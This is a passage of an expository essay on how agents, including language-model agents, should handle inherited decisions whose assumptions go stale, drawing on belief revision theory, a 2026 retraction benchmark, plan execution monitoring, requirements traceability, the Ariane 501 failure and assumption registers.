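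AGM assumes that new information describes the same state of the world as the old beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that this assumption fails for most changes to databases. For example, an instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5% doesn't mean that the old figure was wrong. They reserved "revision" for new information about a static world and used "update" for changing beliefs to match a world that has changed.

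Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of suppliers A and B holds a security certificate, but not which. It then learns that B holds one. The two operations treat the agent's original possibilities differently:

| Before the news | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Only A holds a certificate | Ruled out | A and B both hold one |
| Only B holds a certificate | Only B holds one | Only B holds one |

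In revision, the agent treats the news as a fact about the original situation and concludes that A has no certificate. AGM requires this conclusion. Because the news doesn't contradict anything in K, by vacuity the agent adds it without removing anything, and "exactly one" together with "B" implies "not A". In update, the agent treats the news as the result of an event, such as B passing an audit last week, and considers what each original possibility would look like after that event. If A held the certificate before, nothing suggests that it has lost it, so the agent concludes that B holds a certificate and leaves open whether A does.

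Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed attaching times to sentences, which makes it easy to record the difference between revision and update. Suppose t₁ is the time of the original note and t₂ is the time of the news. Revision adds "B holds a certificate at t₁", which conflicts with A holding the only certificate at t₁. Update adds "B holds a certificate at t₂", which implies nothing about A. An agent therefore needs to know when B obtained its certificate, which may be long before the date of the message that mentions it.

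The result also depends on why the agent believed that exactly one supplier held a certificate. If the agent had only observed this, it may stop being true when B passes an audit. If the certifying body allows only one holder at a time, the restriction still applies at t₂, and update too should give the result that A no longer has the certificate. A note that reads only "one of them is certified" doesn't show which case applies.

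Most stale assumptions call for update, because the world has changed since someone recorded them. If A raises its price to $1.10, update changes the current price and keeps the recorded $0.40 as the correct price six months ago. An agent that revised instead would conclude that the original quote was wrong, and might then distrust B's price because it came from the same comparison. It might even dispute old invoices that A had calculated correctly.

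Revision is right when the record was wrong from the start, as with the badly configured test of the in-house tool. Ghimire and Damian found many such errors in instruction files.

Update also has limits. In the table, it carries every original possibility forward and never uses the news to rule one out. A real message can both report a change and rule out a possibility, for example by announcing B's new certificate and mentioning that A has never had one. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) traces Katsuno and Mendelzon's update operation to several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

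### Whether to keep the reasons

AGM's belief set K contains conclusions but not the reasons for them. Doyle classes AGM as a coherence theory. In such a theory, a belief may stay as long as it fits with the others, whatever its origin, and each change should preserve as many beliefs as possible. In a foundations theory, someone may hold a belief only if they have a satisfactory reason for it. Doyle's own truth-maintenance system is the usual example of a foundations theory.

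An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a list of conclusions leaves out how they depend on each other. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't.

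Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman both argued against keeping track of the reasons for beliefs. Harman pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often kept believing it after the evidence had been discredited. Doyle replied that a reasoning program should be useful, and that it can be useful without copying human habits.

Harman also held that a person may keep accepting something until there is a special reason to stop. Doyle answered that a foundations system can include this principle as a reason. In his notation, each belief gets a justification with an empty in-list and "this belief has been directly challenged" on its out-list, so the belief stands by default.

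Gärdenfors objected that tracking the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because justifications are seldom withdrawn. Doyle noted that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much effort it takes. When no justification uses an out-list, updating the labels takes time that grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, while revising by a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time.

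Gärdenfors also argued that the ranking can take the place of reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that he is wearing it. If they give up the belief about rain, they keep the belief about the hat only if "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" is more entrenched than "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat". The ranking therefore encodes whether rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat. Doyle answered that a ranking with all this information would take about as much work to maintain as the reasons themselves. He also thought that users would find it easier to enter an inference as a reason than to work out how it changes a ranking.

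Two years later, *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proved that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. But this doesn't mean that a bare list of conclusions is enough. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argue that any account of revision needs the arguments behind beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) reaches the related conclusion that AGM fails even as a coherence theory, because a logically closed set doesn't distinguish derived beliefs from underived ones.

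An agent that inherits the note "Use service A" usually gets neither reasons nor a ranking. Under a strict foundations theory, it would discard the note and every other instruction that came without a reason. Many of those are presumably still sound, so the agent would over-invalidate on a large scale. Under Harman's principle, it would keep the note until something challenged it. But news that the agreement has ended challenges the note only if the agent knows that the choice depended on the agreement.

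A lack of trouble does not show that the note is sound either, since A keeps accepting pages after the agreement ends. Gärdenfors's premise that justifications seldom fail is also doubtful for old decisions about prices, contracts and software.

Harman's default seems reasonable where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. Where a mistake could do serious harm or be hard to reverse, the agent should first try to reconstruct the reasons by working out what would have to be true for the note to make sense and checking whether it is. The reconstruction may miss the real reason, so it is a poor substitute for a sentence or two of explanation written in the earlier session, which would have taken little effort.

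### Language models after a withdrawal

Even an agent that has all the reasons for a decision must work out what still follows when one of them is withdrawn. Belief-R, a 2024 benchmark by Wilie and colleagues, tested whether language models keep or revise a conclusion when premises are added, but not when they are removed. Two later benchmarks, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, removed premises that supported an answer, but only where the answer should then change, so a model that abandoned its conclusion after every such removal would do well on those items.

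In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had a model answer a question from a body of evidence E₀, then sent a message withdrawing some items R and asked the same question again. The correct second answer is whatever follows from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R, and the test included cases in which the first answer should stand. The message doesn't deny the withdrawn items, so the task is a form of contraction.

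In the simplest task, SimplePriority, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the highest-scoring candidate if none has priority. In one item, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The message then withdraws B's priority, but the answer is still B because B has the highest score. In the paired case, the candidate with priority swaps scores with another candidate, so withdrawing priority changes the answer.

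The researchers also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to track where they are. In FOLIO, it judges whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. In ProofWriter, it makes the same judgment from facts and rules, and some conclusions have alternative support. For example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the message withdraws "Anne is blue", Anne must still be quiet because she is kind.

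The table gives average accuracy for ten open-weight models. In the direct format a model gives only its answer, while in the reasoning format it writes a brief reason first.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stand, direct | Answer should change, direct | Answer should stand, reasoning | Answer should change, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
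| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The high scores on cases where the answer should change are weaker evidence of good revision than they seem. On SimplePriority, a model could get all of those cases right by always eliminating the candidate that lost priority and choosing the best of the others, but it would then get every case wrong where the answer should stay the same. OLMo-3-7B came close to this pattern, scoring 98.9% where the answer should change and 0.2% where it should not. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the changed answer is always "unknown", so a model that answers "unknown" after any withdrawal would also get every case right where the answer should change.

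SimplePriority gives the clearest result because nearly every first answer was right. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, many models had trouble with the original question, so some of the later errors are ordinary logic errors. The FOLIO test set also comes from only 24 source cases, expanded to 500 by renaming, reordering and negating.

Scores varied widely around the 46.7% average. Where the answer should stand, Qwen3-32B scored 97.8% on SimplePriority and Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1%, but Qwen3-14B scored only 17.1%. Success on this simple task didn't guarantee success elsewhere, since Qwen3-32B fell from 82.2% to 40.8% on FOLIO when the answer should have stood. The models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none is close to the strongest systems of late 2026. The experiment therefore shows that this error exists and that a one-sided test would miss it, but it doesn't show how often a current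 frontier agent makes it.

Written reasoning helped on average, and the brief explanations show two kinds of mistake. In one SimplePriority item, S scores 837, X scores 774 and U scores 701, and the message withdraws S's priority. Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B both stated the rule correctly but then chose X as the highest scorer. They had excluded S altogether, although the message withdrew only its priority. In a ProofWriter item, Qwen3-32B wrote that a statement could no longer be derived but then answered "false" instead of "unknown". This confuses contraction with accepting the opposite, which is the same error as treating an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one.

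Park and colleagues also gave five of the models specific instructions, such as to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. These instructions raised direct accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stand, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. The gain was 8.6 points on SimplePriority, but accuracy on FOLIO fell by 0.8 points. Because the researchers generated the first answers separately for the runs without instructions, such small differences may not come from the instructions alone.

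They also looked for signs that the earlier answer was misleading the models. Blocking the last position of the input from attending to that answer raised accuracy by only 0.9 points on SimplePriority cases where the answer should not change. Blocking attention to the evidence instead lowered it by 12.3 points. The other datasets showed no consistent pattern, and the comparison used separately generated conversations, so it doesn't identify a cause.

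Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the same five models on correct answers after withdrawals, separately for each dataset. When the withdrawal should not have changed the answer, average accuracy on the dataset used for training rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, and all five models reached at least 98.8% on SimplePriority. Little of this carried over to other tasks. Models trained only on SimplePriority gained an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned each task's pattern more than a general habit of checking what support remains.

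## Monitoring the conditions a plan depends on

The language models that Park and colleagues tested had to work out which conclusions still followed after someone withdrew a piece of evidence. A planning program can do much of this work in advance. While building a plan, it can compute and store, for each step, what must be true for the remaining steps to succeed. Checking the plan later only requires comparing a short list of conditions with the current facts. This is part of execution monitoring, which means deciding whether to continue with a plan while carrying it out.

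### Triangle tables

One of the first systems to monitor the conditions its plans depended on was the one that controlled Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the system's two main programs. STRIPS made plans, and PLANEX supervised their execution. STRIPS represented an action by its preconditions and by the facts it adds and deletes. In one example, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door into room 2 and then push the box through the door into room 1.

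PLANEX uses a triangle table, which shows where each step gets the facts it needs. In this simplified version, an asterisk marks a fact that the step in that row, or the goal, requires:

| Row | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to room 2 | robot in room 1\*; door connects the rooms\* | | |
| Step 2: push the box to room 1 | box in room 2\*; door connects the rooms\* | robot in room 2\* | |
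| Goal | | | box in room 1\*; robot in room 1 |

A step's kernel is the set of conditions for carrying on from that step. It consists of the marked facts in that step's row and the rows below it, excluding the columns for that step and later ones. The kernel for step 2 is that the box is in room 2, the door connects the rooms and the robot is in room 2. "Box in room 1" is not in this kernel because step 2 will make it true.

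After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backwards and carries out the step that belongs to the first one that is true. If someone else has already moved the box to room 1, the goal's kernel is true and the robot stops. If the push fails and the box stays in room 2 with the robot, the kernel for step 2 is still true and the robot pushes again. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan. Fritz (2005) notes in *Execution Monitoring* that PLANEX can repeat a step forever if its description of the action is wrong, for example when the box is too heavy to move.

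### Regressing the goal through the remaining steps

Fritz also observed that a kernel is the goal regressed through the rest of the plan. To regress a set of conditions through an action is to find what must be true before the action for those conditions to be true after it. For a STRIPS action a and a set of conditions ψ, the result is

R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a),

as long as a deletes nothing in ψ. In words, remove whatever the action will supply and add whatever the action needs. If the action deletes one of the conditions, no starting state will do.

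Suppose the agent in the document-service example plans to process its batch in three steps, and its goal is to have the text in the archive:

| Step | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the pages to A | scans ready; transfer lawful; account open | pages at A |
| 2. Fetch the text | pages at A; account open | text received |
| 3. File the text | text received; archive writable | text in archive |

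None of the steps deletes anything. Working backwards from the goal gives the conditions for each remaining part of the plan:

- Before step 3: {text received, archive writable}.
- Before step 2: {archive writable, pages at A, account open}. Step 2 supplies "text received", so that condition drops out.
- Before step 1: {archive writable, account open, scans ready, transfer lawful}. Step 1 supplies "pages at A".

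The archive is on the list for step 1 even though only step 3 uses it. An agent that checked only the preconditions of its next step would pay A and then discover that the archive was full. Lawfulness matters only until the pages have been sent. If the agreement ends while A is processing them, the remaining steps still work as described. If the law also forbids A to keep the pages after the agreement ends, someone has to add that condition to step 2, because regression can't produce a condition that is missing from the description of the actions. Price is on none of the lists, since the plan works whatever A charges.

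A plan can also look broken because it requires its steps to follow an unnecessarily strict order. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck treat a plan that only partly specifies the order of its steps as viable as long as at least one permitted order can still reach the goal. On five sets of standard planning problems, this let an agent continue in up to 2.5 times as many states as it could with a single fixed sequence. That figure is approximate because it counts some states that could never occur.

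### Causal links

A causal link records a condition together with the step that produces it and the step that needs it. In the plan above, one link records that "send the pages" produces the condition "pages at A", which "fetch the text" needs. A causal link resembles a justification in a truth-maintenance system, but it also shows how long the condition has to last. The resemblance is partly historical, since early work on recording dependencies in plans inspired the first research on truth maintenance, according to Polyak and Tate's *Rationale in Planning*.

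A planner by Hayes recorded which parts of a plan followed from each decision, which limited how much it had to replan after a failure. In one example, a robot planned to reach a box through one door and push it through another. If the robot found the first door locked, the planner looked up the decision to use that door and discarded only the parts of the plan that followed from it. The planner kept the choice of box and the route for pushing the box.

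Reece and Tate, in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, turned each causal link into a monitor. The monitor starts when the condition must begin to hold and expires after the step that needs it. This gives earlier warning than checking preconditions just before each step, which matters when steps take days. If the condition is lost but another step that can supply it has yet to run, the system ignores the loss for now. Otherwise the agent can restore the condition with another action, have the planner repair the plan, or abandon the task if too little time remains.

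### Monitors generated from the plan's reasons

The methods so far monitor only the agent's chosen plan. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) also monitors the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. It extends the planning program Prodigy to deal with changes that happen during planning. Whenever Prodigy makes a decision, it creates monitors for the facts that influenced it. A monitor fires when its fact changes, and Prodigy can then consider changing the plan.

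Plan-based monitors track facts that the current plan depends on. Alternative-based monitors track facts that could make a rejected option more attractive. Both classes come in three types:

- A subgoal monitor tracks a precondition that the planner could achieve by adding steps.
- A usability-condition monitor tracks a precondition outside the planner's control, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter.
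- A quantified-condition monitor tracks a set when a precondition covers all its members, such as "every package in Pittsburgh is on a truck".

The planner can respond by adding steps, cutting steps that are no longer necessary, or jumping to another option:

| Type | Plan-based monitor | Alternative-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | Condition lost: add or jump. Condition gained: cut | Condition gained: jump |
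| Usability condition | Condition lost: jump | Condition gained: jump |
| Quantified condition | Set grows: add or jump. Set shrinks: cut | Set shrinks: jump |

In the document-service example, the agreement is a usability condition of the plan to use A, because the agent can't renew it. If the agreement ends, the agent has to jump to another option. "Every page in the batch has gone to A" is a quantified condition, so a late delivery of scans adds work to the plan and a withdrawn file cuts work from it. If the plan includes converting the scans to A's file format and A starts accepting the original format, a subgoal monitor lets the agent cut the conversion.

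The in-house tool needs an alternative-based monitor because the agent rejected it and it doesn't yet meet the usability condition of reading handwriting. When a new version can read handwriting, the monitor fires and signals a possible jump to that tool, even though nothing about A has changed.

B's price also needs an alternative-based monitor, but this goes slightly beyond the original system, which ignored differences in cost between actions. The session that chose A would store the condition "B costs less than A", which was false at the time. If B cuts its price from $0.90 to $0.30, the condition becomes true and the monitor fires. The plan-based monitors don't fire, because A's price, the agreement and A's ability to read the pages haven't changed. If B cuts its price only to $0.70, the condition is still false and the agent can continue without reconsidering.

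### Veloso, Pollack and Cox's experiments

The main experiment used an artificial problem in which the planner had to build a chain of steps to reach a goal. The length of the chain depended on a number n, which the researchers varied from 1 to 30. Each step in the main chain could use either of two resources, but only the first was available at the start. After 0, 10 or 20 planning steps, the researchers made the second resource available and made the condition just before the goal true, so that a single step was now enough to reach the goal.

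When nothing changed, planning time rose with n. When the change occurred, the monitors let the planner switch to the one-step plan and finish sooner. They saved less time when the change came later, because the planner had already done much of the work on the longer plan. Veloso and colleagues report the times only in a graph.

In a second experiment, both resources were available at the start, but no action could replace either one. The researchers then removed the one the plan was using. With monitoring, the planner switched to the other resource and produced a correct plan of the same length, whereas without monitoring it produced a plan that could not work.

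Another test used quantified conditions in a simplified military problem, where making a river impassable meant destroying every crossing that troops could use. When a new crossing appeared during planning, the planner added a goal to destroy it, and when a crossing became unusable, the planner removed the steps for destroying it.

Veloso and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They designed the main problem so that a shortcut would appear where a monitor would detect it, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often real plans would benefit. Sensing added little overhead in these tests, but they expected the overhead to matter more with many monitors. They had not yet developed a way to decide whether to act when a monitor detects a change.

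### Checking that a plan is still the best one

Fritz criticised Prodigy's alternative-based monitors for assuming that a planner can judge a rejected option without exploring it. Two years later, *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) proposed a more exact method. With each step, the planner stores the regressed conditions for the rest of the plan, a formula for the plan's cost, and the corresponding conditions and cost formulas for the alternatives it considered. The formulas refer to the state in which the agent will carry out the step, so the agent can evaluate them without planning again.

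When the actual state differs from the predicted one, the program lists the facts that differ and recalculates only the formulas that contain them. It keeps the current plan if that plan still works and no feasible alternative now looks better. Otherwise it makes a new plan.

In one of their examples, an agent can buy goods at either of two markets. The first is closer but charges more. If the agent has to buy a larger quantity, the second market can become the better choice even though neither price has changed.

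The same can happen with the two document services. Suppose B now charges $0.30 per 1,000 pages plus a $50 set-up fee, while A still charges $0.40 with no fee. For n thousand pages, A costs 0.40n dollars and B costs 50 + 0.30n, so the costs are equal at 500,000 pages. A batch of 200,000 pages costs $80 with A and $110 with B. If the batch grows to a million pages, A costs $400 and B costs $350. An agent that monitored only the prices would miss this change, but if it had stored the formulas, they would show that the number of pages matters too.

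Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on 2,574 cases from a purchasing problem of this kind. In each case they solved the original problem and then changed one fact, for example by multiplying a price by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The program classified the plans as follows:

| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| Plan confirmed as still optimal | 1,785 |
| Plan no longer works | 105 |
| Plan may no longer be optimal, so replan | 684 |

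In 340 of the 684 uncertain cases, replanning showed that the original plan was still optimal, so about half of these warnings were unnecessary. The unnecessary warnings arise because the planner has only partly explored most alternatives and relies on an optimistic estimate for the unexplored part of each. An alternative can look better on that estimate but turn out to be worse or fail to reach the goal. Fritz and McIlraith proved that, under the method's assumptions, the remaining plan is optimal whenever the program continues without replanning, so the method never misses a needed warning.

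The check was on average 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch, and slower in only eight cases. In 545 cases the change affected no fact that mattered to the plan or its alternatives, so the program had nothing to recalculate. In a second set of problems, about scheduling, the check was on average about 140 times as fast.

### When to reopen a settled decision

Even a quick check takes some effort, and changing a decision can disrupt others. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that this is why people with limited time benefit from settled intentions. Someone who has settled on A can work out how to send it the pages, ignore options that conflict with using it, and let colleagues name it in the privacy notice. This planning would be worth little if the choice were reopened every morning. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, argues that intentions should have a far more modest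 role in the theory of practical rationality than Bratman and others give them. But whichever theory is right, reconsidering takes time, which is a practical reason to leave most decisions alone.

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque treat an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. An agent can also hold a persistent goal relative to a further condition q, and may then drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. For an inherited decision, q should include the assumptions behind it.

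For "use service A", the condition q could be "A is the cheapest lawful service that can read the pages, and the in-house tool cannot read them." If the agreement ends, q becomes false and the agent can reconsider. A note that says only "use service A" has no q, so an agent committed to it would keep using A after the agreement ends, because A still accepts pages and using it is neither impossible nor finished.

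How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends partly on how fast its world changes. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described an adjustable simulation for testing strategies for reconsidering plans. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff then used a simplified version in which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time on reviews that changed nothing. Bold agents did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept pursuing holes that had disappeared.

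The advantage can reverse. If every hole is ten minutes away, a cautious agent that spends 12 seconds on a review after each minute of movement needs 12 minutes to arrive. A bold agent discovers that a hole has disappeared only when it gets there.

| Chance per minute that the hole disappears | Bold agent, holes per hour | Cautious agent, holes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

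An agent can use different policies for different assumptions. It could leave the choice of A settled while the agreement has years to run, but check prices before each large batch. Ideally, it would reopen a decision only when doing so would change it. Monitors help an agent get closer to this ideal by letting it keep to its plan without reconsidering it until something relevant happens. In Fritz and McIlraith's purchasing tests, an agent that replanned after every change would have needed a different plan in only 449 of 2,574 cases (17%). They chose the changes systematically, so the share in a real setting could be quite different. Monitoring also takes resources, and Craig Boutilier's *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* weighs these against the value of the information.

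### Unrecorded reasons and uninterpreted news

Prodigy can create alternative-based monitors because it builds its options from a fixed set of actions and records the options it rejects. If a supplier C enters the market next year, no monitor will fire, because no earlier option involved C. Fritz and McIlraith's guarantee likewise covers only plans made from the actions in the program's model.

A language model agent has no such list unless it writes one. Its note would have to include B's price and the in-house tool's failure on handwriting for later sessions to build alternative-based monitors. These facts are easy to leave out because they describe services the agent decided not to use.

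The planning systems also receive changes in a form they can use immediately. In Prodigy, each change arrives as a statement that the program can match directly against its monitors. Fritz and McIlraith assume that some other process has supplied the actual state of the world. Reece and Tate acknowledge that their approach is limited by how well the agent senses changes, because their monitors respond to updates in the agent's model of the world and do not look for changes themselves.

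An agent that reads emails and web pages has to derive those updates from text. In Merimi and colleagues' restaurant example, a monitor for "the restaurant has electricity at 20:30" would have fired only after the agent worked out that the announced power cut would affect the restaurant.

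## How engineers trace decisions to assumptions

A planner such as Prodigy can monitor the reasons behind a plan because it records them automatically. People who design software and machines have to write their reasons down by hand, and their successors often lack this record. Engineers address this problem with traceability, the ability to follow a requirement or decision back to its origins and forward to what people built on it. A requirement is a condition that a system should meet, and a requirements specification is the document that collects these conditions for the developers.

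### Why origins get lost

In 1994 Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein published a study of traceability problems involving more than 100 practitioners. They distinguished links made before the specification from links made after it. The earlier links connect a requirement to its source, such as an interview, a law or an older system. The later links connect it to the designs, code and tests that implement it. Gotel and Finkelstein concluded that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from missing links to sources.

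In the document-service example, a later link connects the decision to use service A to the script that uploads the pages. The earlier links connect that decision to the price lists, the agreement and the failed handwriting test. An agent with only the link to the script can find the code to change if the organisation drops A, but it can't tell whether the organisation should drop A.

*A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle, 2024) examined 77 articles from 1992 to 2022. Links from requirements to their sources are harder to manage than links to code and tests, because code and tests have a regular structure, while sources include meeting notes, interview transcripts and photographs. The people who can create a link are also often not the ones who need it. The session that chose A could have listed its reasons in a few lines,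 but it had finished its work and only later sessions would have benefited.

Links also help people find requirements with no source. Such a requirement may express something everyone involved knew but nobody wrote down, or it may no longer be necessary. Searching a coding agent's instruction file for instructions with no source would return most of the file.

### What a specification takes for granted

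Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained in a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, why a correct program can still fail its users. Their argument is usually written as

S, D ⊨ R.

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the program must do at its interface with the world. D is domain knowledge, facts about the world that are true regardless of what the program does. The formula means that R must be true whenever S and D are true.

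For the document service, the three parts could be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| R | The archive holds the text of every page, and every transfer abroad was lawful |
| S | The program sends each page to A and files the text that A returns |
| D | A returns the text of every page, including handwritten ones; the agreement makes the transfers lawful |

When the agreement ends, D becomes false. S and D still entail R, but the argument no longer gives any assurance about the pages in today's batch. Only a check on D can reveal the problem, because the program still does exactly what S describes and so passes every test written from S.

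*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as containing enough for a programmer to build the machine "without further environment knowledge." D can therefore disappear from the working documents without causing trouble at the time. An agent that inherits only S can likewise work from it without knowing D.

The formula covers whether a solution works, but not why someone preferred it. A program that uses B could meet the same requirement, so the price difference doesn't appear in the argument for A. An engineer has to separately record how A compares with B and the in-house tool.

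Zave and Jackson also separate statements about how the world is from statements about how people want it to be. Instruction files often mix the two, so labeling each line, for example as "fact" or "rule", would help an agent decide whether to correct the file or the code.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

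The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, one active and the other ready to take over. Part of the software aligned the measuring platform before launch. Its results were meaningless once the rocket was moving, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team resume a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it. But the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

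The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

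Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The software was designed to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit had shut down for the same reason at most 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

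The rocket inherited at least three decisions that contributed to the failure:

| Inherited decision | Assumption behind it | Situation on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep aligning after lift-off | The team may need to resume a stopped countdown quickly | The new launch preparation did not need this |
| Leave the velocity value unprotected | The value will fit into 16 bits | The new flight path made it too large |
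| Shut down a unit after any error | Errors are random hardware faults, so the backup will still work | The same software error stopped both units |

The conversion would not have failed in flight if someone had removed the alignment when the reason for running it disappeared. Keeping it had looked harmless because, at worst, it seemed to waste some computing. The failure is an argument for withdrawing decisions that have lost their reasons, even when following them seems harmless.

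The assumption about the velocity value failed because people moved the software from Ariane 4 to a rocket that the assumption didn't describe. It was presumably still true of Ariane 4, which was still in use, so a review date might not have caught the problem, but a note that the assumption applied only to Ariane 4's flight path could have. An agent faces the same risk when someone copies an instruction file from one project into another.

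The Inquiry Board praised the "completeness and traceability" of the programme's documents. Yet it found no reference in the source code to the justification for leaving three variables unprotected. The partners had agreed on the underlying assumption, but the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers.

They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the requirements for the inertial reference system, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped this in 1992. The Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for that change, but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that the unit was suitable. It also wanted to require a statement of operating limits for every mission-critical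 device, which would have let engineers compare the unit's limits with the new flight path.

### Records that keep the assumptions

The simplest record of dependencies is a traceability matrix. Each row is a source, each column is something that people derived from a source, and a cross marks a direct link. Suppose the organisation's backup plan is to use B, which also processes data abroad:

| Source | Use service A | Backup plan: use B | Privacy notice | Upload script |
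|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists of A and B | × | | | |
| Agreement on sending data abroad | × | × | | |
| Failed handwriting test | × | × | | |
| Use service A | | | × | × |

When the agreement ends, an agent reads along the agreement's row and finds the backup plan and the choice of A. It then reads along the row for the choice of A and finds the privacy notice and the upload script. Reading down a decision's column gives the reasons for that decision.

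A cross doesn't show how several sources combine. If the customers' consent were a second legal basis for using A, the matrix would have one more cross in that column. The choice of A would still be flagged when the agreement ended, even though the consent alone would justify it. An agent that withdrew every flagged decision would withdraw some that were still justified, so it should treat a cross as a reason to check the decision. The justifications in a truth-maintenance system avoid this problem, but they take more work to write.

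Software teams often use architecture decision records, a format that the software architect Michael Nygard proposed in 2011. Each record is a short text file with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard was concerned that newcomers who find a past decision without its reasons can only blindly accept it or blindly change it. Chakrabarti explains the growth of instruction files in a similar way.

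A decision record describes the situation on the day someone wrote it, but the format has no field for when to review the decision. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed in work for the US Army, gives planners a way to tell when a review is due. Planners identify assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable to plausible events. For these they define signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that an assumption is weakening. They also plan shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For example, if a plan assumes that an agreement with a foreign supplier will continue, negotiating a renewal would be a shaping action, and finding a domestic supplier would be a hedging action.

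Project managers often keep such information in an assumption register, with an owner and a review date for each entry. The earlier session could have combined a decision record with a small register. The names and dates here are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use service A to turn scanned documents into text |
| Status | Accepted on 2 June 2026 |
| Scope | Customer forms, many of them handwritten |
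| Rejected options | B, at $0.90 per 1,000 pages; the in-house tool, version 3.1, which failed on handwriting |
| Consequences | Customer data goes abroad; the privacy notice must name A |

| Assumption and evidence | Owner | Next review | Signpost | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A costs less than B: price lists of 2 June | Purchasing | Before any batch over 100,000 pages | Either supplier announces new prices | Compare both prices again |
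| Sending pages to A is lawful: the agreement | Legal | 1 March 2027 | A party gives notice, or a court rules on the agreement | Stop sending pages at once |
| The in-house tool cannot read handwriting: test of 20 pages on default settings | Tools team | 1 September 2026 | A new version appears | Repeat the test on the same pages |

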